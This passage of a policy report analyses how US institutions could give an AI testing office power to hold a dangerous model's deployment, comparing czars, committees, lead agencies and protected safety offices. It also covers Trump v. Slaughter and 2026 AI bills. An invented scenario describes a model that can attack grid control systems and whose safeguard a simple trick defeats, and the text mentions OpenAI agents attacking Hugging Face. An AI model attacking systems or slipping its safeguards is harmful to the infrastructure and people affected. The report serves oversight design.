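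The new arrangement faced its best-known dispute in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, and they did not press the matter because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle flew safely in July. In 2003 the engineers' concerns had not got past middle management. This time the administrator received the objection in writing and had to take responsibility for rejecting it, but the safety office still could not stop the launch.

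The technical authority remained in place after the shuttle retired in 2011. It is still based mainly on NASA's own directives, which an administrator can rewrite. In July 2025, as the agency was cutting staff, hundreds of current and former employees signed a public letter, the Voyager Declaration. They objected, among other things, to changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety and mission assurance.

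### The president's power to dismiss

A fixed term protects an official only if the president can't end it early. For 91 years, the Supreme Court's decision in *Humphrey's Executor* let Congress restrict the president's power to remove members of many independent commissions. On 29 June 2026 the court overruled it six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and held that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause.

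According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. The Supreme Court reasoned that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, such as by issuing binding rules or suing in federal court. Refusing a reactor licence would almost certainly count, as would refusing to approve an AI model under some future law. Congress can still give such a regulator a term of years, but the president can therefore end it at any time.

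The court's opinion, quoted in the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), leaves a small exception, keeping the old rule for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A purely advisory body such as the nuclear safety board might qualify. If so, Congress could protect an adviser from dismissal or give an official power over companies, but it probably could not do both for the same person.

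Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, and through the president to voters. He wrote that Congress and the courts may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave presidents a licence to defy the laws they must carry out. Roberts's argument is strongest for officials who choose policy. It is weaker for safety inspectors, because voters may never learn that a president dismissed an inspector over an inconvenient finding, and so could not hold him responsible.

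In a ruling the same day, the court left the Federal Reserve's protection in place for now. In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) describes that ruling as narrow. The court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints and supervises. Many heads of safety offices inside departments are probably in that group, perhaps including the director of Naval Reactors. The rule that two secretaries must agree never fully protected the director from a president, who can dismiss both secretaries.

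The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still restrain presidents through procedure, for instance by requiring a quorum before a commission can act. Such a rule holds up companies' work if they need the commission's approval and too many seats are empty. The nuclear safety board's experience shows that a quorum rule can have the opposite effect when a board can only warn, because vacancies stop the warnings while the work continues.

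### The 2025 order on independent agencies

Trump had already sought other forms of control through Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). The order, issued on 18 February 2025, bears on at least three of the five protections at independent regulators such as the NRC.

The order weakens the protection of separate funding by letting the OMB director adjust how these agencies spend their appropriations, and even forbid spending on particular activities, as far as the law allows. An agency could keep its full budget but be barred from spending any of it on a certain kind of inspection. The order also weakens the agencies' power to set conditions for approval by requiring them to send significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. It exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

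The order also limits what officials can say. The legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind everyone in the executive branch, and no employee may officially advance a different reading without permission. The Pantex dispute is partly about the legal extent of the board's jurisdiction. If the attorney general adopted the Energy Department's view, the board's lawyers could probably no longer argue for their own in official letters.

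The order can also be defended on democratic grounds, because presidents get the blame when unelected regulators impose large costs. But it lets the White House narrow a safety office's work through a spending instruction, which may attract less notice than a dismissal.

### What a president can grant and what needs Congress

A president could immediately give a White House safety office some version of all five protections, but most of them would last only as long as the president wanted.

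| Protection | By presidential order | By act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Separate legal mandate | A written mandate that any president can withdraw | A mandate that only another act can remove |
| Separate money | A place in the budget request | An appropriation of its own |
| Fixed term | A promise | A term in law, which the president can cut short if the office has power over private parties |
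| Power to withhold approval | An instruction to agencies to wait for the office's signature | Power over companies, and over agencies even when the president loses interest |
| Right to publish | A standing permission | A duty to report, with dates |

When a law gives a decision to a cabinet secretary, the president may have to press the secretary to refuse. To stop companies, the president needs a law that already covers the case. The government could use export controls for Mythos, but they don't cover biological weapons tests or audits.

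Putting the office in the White House also makes it less independent. The safety director would answer only to a president who wants the dangerous programme to succeed, whereas a second department protects the head of Naval Reactors. Congress could require Senate confirmation, as it did for the drug czar and the cyber director, but after *Slaughter* it probably could not stop the president from dismissing a director who refused an approval.

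Congress has the most freedom when it protects an office's right to publish. A law requiring an office to send Congress a particular document by a set date takes no decision away from the president, and courts can enforce it, as one did when the climate assessment was overdue. No law imposed such a requirement on CAISI, so officials could halt its reports on AI models with an instruction.

The nuclear safety board's law requires it to give Congress a list, every six months, of each written request for information that the energy secretary denied. Congress could copy this clause almost word for word. The board can submit the list without a quorum, and Lee signed the July 2026 list alone. Her term ends in October 2027.

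## One safety dispute run through each arrangement

The nuclear safety board can publish its objections but can't stop work. Naval Reactors has that power but mostly checks itself. Their histories are hard to compare because they involve different disputes, so this section applies the same invented dispute to each arrangement.

Suppose a national AI programme spends $10 billion a year across four agencies. The Energy Department supplies the computers, the Defense Department will be the first to use the new model, and the NSA wants the model for its own operations. Commerce employs the 40 people who test the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department but has its own mission and powers, so it counts as a separate party here.

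The programme plans to deploy the model on 15 March. On 1 March the testers find that it can break into the control systems of an electricity grid without human help, and that a simple trick defeats the safeguard against this. They ask for a 60-day hold, until 14 May, to repair the safeguard and test it again. The defence secretary refuses because a rival country is close to deploying a similar model.

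The secretary can point out that the programme spends about $1.6 billion in 60 days, although most of its researchers and computers would have other work during the hold. At $300,000 a person, the testers cost $12 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the programme's budget. The testers may also be wrong about the danger. The arrangements differ in who can order the hold, who can appeal, and what happens on 15 March if the president does nothing.

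### The two weeks before deployment

A personal czar can't order a hold. On 3 March the czar calls the agencies to the White House, sides with the testers and hints that the president agrees. If the defence secretary believes the president does agree, the hold begins that day. If not, the secretary keeps to the schedule without needing to appeal, and the model goes out on 15 March unless the czar and the commerce secretary can reach the president.

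An interagency committee like the NSTC decides by consensus, and the Defense Department is a member. The department can ask for more tests, suggest softer wording or take ten days to clear the draft. The chair can send the dispute up to the science adviser and the president, but if neither answers, the committee may still be discussing the hold when the model is in use. Its members might later agree on a common test for the next model.

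A statutory coordinator with the drug czar's powers could do more. Budget review would be too slow to help in March, but the coordinator could send the Defense Department a fund control notice telling it not to spend programme money on deployment before 14 May. If the president did nothing, the notice would stand, and the defence secretary would have to get it withdrawn. Enforcement would be weak, because the drug czar's law leaves it to the secretary to discipline officials who ignore a notice. The law also leaves out intelligence programmes unless someone brings them in, so the NSA could go ahead. Congress wrote the power to manage drug spending, and OMB might object to using it to delay a deployment on safety grounds.

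With a lead agency, the result depends on which agency leads. If the Defense Department leads, the secretary who wants the model also decides on the hold. The commerce secretary can appeal to the president, but the model is deployed unless the president intervenes. If Commerce leads under a presidential directive, it can announce a hold, but the Pentagon can treat it as advice. Even a lead agency with compulsory powers like those of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, couldn't bind the military or the NSA. Energy could refuse to run the model on its computers, but that would stop the Pentagon only if it had no copy of its own.

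The director of a joint programme office, like the one that ran Operation Warp Speed, could move the date with one email, because the office controls the pooled money and staff of all four agencies. But the director's job is to deliver the model. If the director refuses, the testers can appeal to the secretaries who oversee the office, including the defence secretary. If the president doesn't intervene, the director's decision stands. Warp Speed's vaccines had a separate check only because the FDA stayed outside the joint office.

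In the last arrangement, one department leads the programme, but the testers work in a protected safety office with all five protections, including its own legal mandate and the power to withhold approval. By law, no agency may deploy a model until the office's director signs, so the director can block deployment by leaving the form unsigned, without ordering a hold. The defence secretary must then appeal to the president, and if the president does nothing, the model remains undeployed.

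| Arrangement | 15 March, if the president does nothing | A rival agency objects | The president's attention moves on | The people in charge change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal czar | Model goes out | Partly: works while agencies believe the president agrees | Fails | Fails |
| Committee | Model goes out | Fails | Fails | Partly: an agreed test may last |
| Statutory coordinator with budget review | Notice stands, with weak enforcement and a gap for the NSA | Partly | Partly | Partly: the powers last, but a successor can withdraw the notice |
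| Lead agency | The lead's choice stands | Passes only if the lead wants the hold and can enforce it | Same | Fails: a new secretary can reverse it |
| Joint programme office | The director's choice stands | Passes only if the director wants the hold | Same | Fails: the departments can rewrite their agreement |
| Lead agency plus protected safety office | Model waits | Passes | Passes | Partly: the president can probably replace the director |

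The scores are judgements, and the last row has the least direct evidence. The nearest precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. It shut all five of its licensed reactors in 1985 because of safety problems and needed the NRC's agreement to restart them. The first restarted in 1988. The NRC could delay another part of the government for years, but no cabinet secretary was warning it that a rival country was about to win.

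Congress has set up a weaker check inside the Pentagon. A 1983 law created a director of operational test and evaluation, who must report on a major weapon's tests before it can go into full production. The law requires only a report, so the defense secretary can still buy a weapon that did badly. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss even a protected office's director on 14 March and appoint an acting director who would sign the next day. Congress could make that harder by requiring an acting director to notify it 30 days before reversing a refusal, but courts might reject this requirement for a military system because the president commands the armed forces. A director might also be too cautious, because people will blame the office more readily for an accident than for a delay. Having holds expire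 after 60 days unless the director renews them and publishes the reasons would limit this.

### The argument for a coordinator

Supporters of a White House coordinator could make their case in four steps, each of which has a reply.

1. A dangerous capability concerns several agencies at once, so none of them sees the whole risk. The June 2026 order on frontier AI supports this, because its threshold counted only hacking ability.
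2. A lead agency will judge the risk by its own mission. The Atomic Energy Commission did, but coordinators have interests too, as the cyber director's office showed when it took sides in May 2026.
3. Someone close to the president can settle a dispute in hours. That's true, but the speed works for either side, as it did for David Sacks when he telephoned Trump about the May order.
4. Therefore a coordinator should decide whether to hold a model. This doesn't follow from the other claims, which support gathering every agency's information in one place. Deciding on a hold requires legal power over the agencies. An official with that power would be a regulator inside the White House, and would need protection from the president's staff down the hall.

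### The argument for a single lead

A single lead makes it clear who gives the orders. When several agencies share a decision, each can blame another, as the State Department did over the airline bomber's visa. If one secretary is responsible, everyone knows whom to ask for the hold and whom to blame for refusing it. This is a good argument, but clear authority also makes it easy to order deployment. In the invented case, the Pentagon's chain of command is clear, and it leads to the person who wants the model deployed on 15 March.

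Supporters add that departments last longer than White House offices, and the empty pandemic office is evidence for this. But a small safety team inside a department is less secure than the department itself. While Commerce survived 2026 without difficulty, its AI testing centre, CAISI, lost two directors and its right to publish.

Supporters conclude from these points that one department should both run the programme and decide when it is safe. Only the first part has much support, because a single set of priorities helps a department run a programme but makes it worse at checking whether the programme is safe. A separate safety office does bring back the divided authority that supporters of a single lead want to remove, but only over one question, and with a rule set in advance for what happens if the department and the office disagree.

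### When rivalry helps

Both arguments treat overlap between agencies as a defect, a view the political scientist Martin Landau disputed in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Cars have two brake circuits in case one fails, and Landau thought government needed overlapping agencies for the same reason. If reformers merge two such agencies to save money, the one that remains has no second agency to catch its mistakes.

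How much a second check helps depends on who can stop the work. Suppose two testing teams make unrelated mistakes, each missing a real danger one time in ten and wrongly objecting to a safe model one time in twenty.

| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of holding a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One team tests | 10% | 5% |
| Two teams test, and either can impose a hold | 1% | About 10% |
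| Two teams test, and both must agree to a hold | 19% | 0.25% |

Duplication therefore makes the programme safer only if one objection is enough to stop deployment. In the invented case, the defence secretary might respond to Commerce's warning by asking the NSA for a second opinion and deploying unless the NSA also objected. This would nearly double the chance of missing a real danger compared with relying on one team, even though it adds a second review.

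Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, examined Landau's idea in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of public transport in three American metropolitan areas. In Minneapolis and St Paul, two agencies with overlapping planning duties disagreed about building a rail system, and their rivalry gave state legislators competing analyses. The legislators had years to compare them, but testers with two weeks need a rule that settles what happens while a dispute is unresolved.

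Duplicate checks also fail when both teams make the same mistake. AI testers may test the same version of the model, use the same benchmarks and hire from the same few companies. If half of each team's misses come from a shared blind spot, the chance that both miss the danger is about 5 per cent, not 1 per cent. Adding a third team with the same blind spot would hardly reduce the chance that every team misses it.

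A 2004 article by nuclear security scholar Scott Sagan described other ways that adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire. Each guard may relax because others are watching, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. Testers could also become less careful if each assumed that the other agency had covered biological weapons.

The British institute's findings on American models in 2026 offer some support for Landau. Senator Ted Budd argued for duplicate checks when he asked that CAISI and the NSA both do testing. In his letter, he also points to an obstacle in the June order, which he reads as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If one team can't tell others what it found, they may repeat its mistakes or waste days rediscovering its results.

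### Putting the testing centre into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act is the most modest of several 2026 bills that bear on the invented case. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with three other Republicans and a Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). It would establish CAISI in law and keep it within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation.

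The bill would solve some of the problems CAISI had in 2026. The replacement text of 22 June, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send findings directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. So if the commerce secretary sided with the Pentagon on 3 March, the testers could still lawfully put their case to the White House.

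The director could not stop the model, because the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Companies would submit models only by voluntary agreement. The commerce secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, with no fixed term. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The secretary would have to send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget and on any new capabilities that could affect national security, but that report would arrive too late to help in a two-week dispute.

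The bill would also bar any government from using information a company gives the centre to regulate that company's related activity. Without this protection, companies might stop cooperating. But a company could argue that the clause also covers what the testers learned from its model, so no one could base a compulsory hold on their findings.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially hired technical experts. Transformer reported that a House rule had kept the bill at $20 million. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The centre would expire five years after the bill became law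 unless Congress renewed it.

In February, four senators from both parties introduced the Senate version, the Future of AI Innovation Act. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, an earlier version cleared a Senate committee by voice vote in 2024. Two years later, Congress still had not written the centre into law, so committee support is a poor guide to whether a bill will pass.

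### The Great American AI Act and the power to stop a model

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would move the centre out of NIST and put it directly under the commerce secretary. The centre would license private auditors, review their reports and refer suspected violations to the attorney general. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one of these auditors, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office.

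The draft protects the centre's funding better than most safety offices' laws protect theirs. The centre could charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers, keep them in a separate Treasury account and spend them without waiting for Congress's yearly appropriation, so a hostile budget director would have less to cut. The centre would also receive up to $100 million a year from Congress for three years, after which it would expire.

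Yet the draft would probably do little about the invented model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain listed ways. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it wouldn't cover the danger if the Pentagon lawfully used the model. Auditors also couldn't make a company follow their recommendations, as Transformer pointed out, although the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the draft's own rules.

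Obernolte and Trahan split the 269-page draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, House members also considered giving the government power to stop models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would give a cabinet secretary such power through emergency orders against models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the developer could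 demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order, and violating one could cost a company $10 million a day.

This settles who can order a hold and who can appeal, but it gives the decision to a cabinet secretary, not to the people who tested the model. If the secretary did nothing, the model would be released. The requirement of imminent danger is another obstacle, because on 1 March the defence secretary could say that nothing would happen for weeks. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop the idea of licensed AI auditors, supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Because the order would apply to the developer, it might not bind a department that already had its own copy of the model.

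Fathom wants competing auditors, which looks like the redundancy Landau describes. But a company that chooses its auditor might choose the most lenient one, and then competition would weaken the check. Fathom answers that the government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable. That would help if the centre had enough staff to notice unreliable work.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to the 60-day hold. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company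 could deploy the model.

That deadline settles a question the June order left open. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that it was unclear what would happen if the order's 30 days ran out before the tests were finished. Gottheimer's rule protects companies from endless delay, a reasonable concern, but it also means an understaffed or unwilling reviewer can let a model through by doing nothing. In the invented case, the reviewer would be the NSA, which is waiting for the model.

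| Proposal | Who could impose a hold | If officials do nothing | Status after the November 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody new | Model goes out | Cleared committee in June; not law |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Nobody directly; the attorney general could go to court | Model goes out | Split into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act | A cabinet secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Model goes out | Trahan is rewriting it |
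| American AI Security Act | The NSA, for up to 60 days | Model goes out after the deadline | Before two House committees |

### After the elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any of these bills that the present Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

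Trahan has begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. On 19 November she published a summary of a version that would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change may win over Democrats who disliked the original limits on state laws, but it may also lose Republicans and companies who supported the bill because of those limits.

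Some Republicans remain interested in AI safety. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven among the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus, which plans to write bills and respond quickly to incidents. Congress also has its own turf conflict. Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. If several committees each claimed part of AI policy, a safety office might warn all of them without any one having to act.

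### Moving the testing centre

Some lawmakers want to move the centre out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the commerce secretary study a move, but only within the department, and wouldn't require it. Transformer reported that lawmakers had discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Energy has supercomputers and experience with national security secrets, Defense has expertise in military uses of AI, and State has expertise in diplomacy.

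In the invented case, a move to Energy or Defense would put the testers under a secretary whose department is waiting for the model. The State Department has less of a stake, but its main expertise is diplomacy, and the Pentagon could ignore its views too. Making the testers a separate agency within Commerce would remove NIST's director from the chain of command, though the commerce secretary could still overrule them. Moving the testers would change who can silence them and perhaps how much money and computing they get, but the power to hold a model would have to come from the law that moved them.

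### Designs for a government AGI project

Some people want Washington to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, in a single national project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would bring the leading companies' researchers into one secure effort, with a chain of command like the military's. He expected that a comfortable lead over China would leave time for safety work. Such a project would resemble the joint programme office, and safety work would get that time only if the project's leaders chose to give it.

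In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project. It called for long-term contracts with companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies, both of which would speed up the work. The recommendation included no separate office that could slow the work down. This arrangement would put the Defense Department in a strong position to settle a dispute like the one over the 60-day hold.

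Later that year Forethought, a research group, leaned against having just one Western AGI project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Landau's argument gives another reason for caution. If several companies build advanced models, one may notice a danger that another missed, but a single project has only the checks its designers include. It would also leave fewer outsiders able to judge whether its testers were right.

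None of the four House bills in the table would start such a project. The closest existing programme is the Genesis Mission. If Congress turned it into an AGI project under the present order, the testers in the invented case would have to persuade the energy secretary to refuse the Pentagon access to the computers. If the secretary declined, they would need the president's attention before 15 March.
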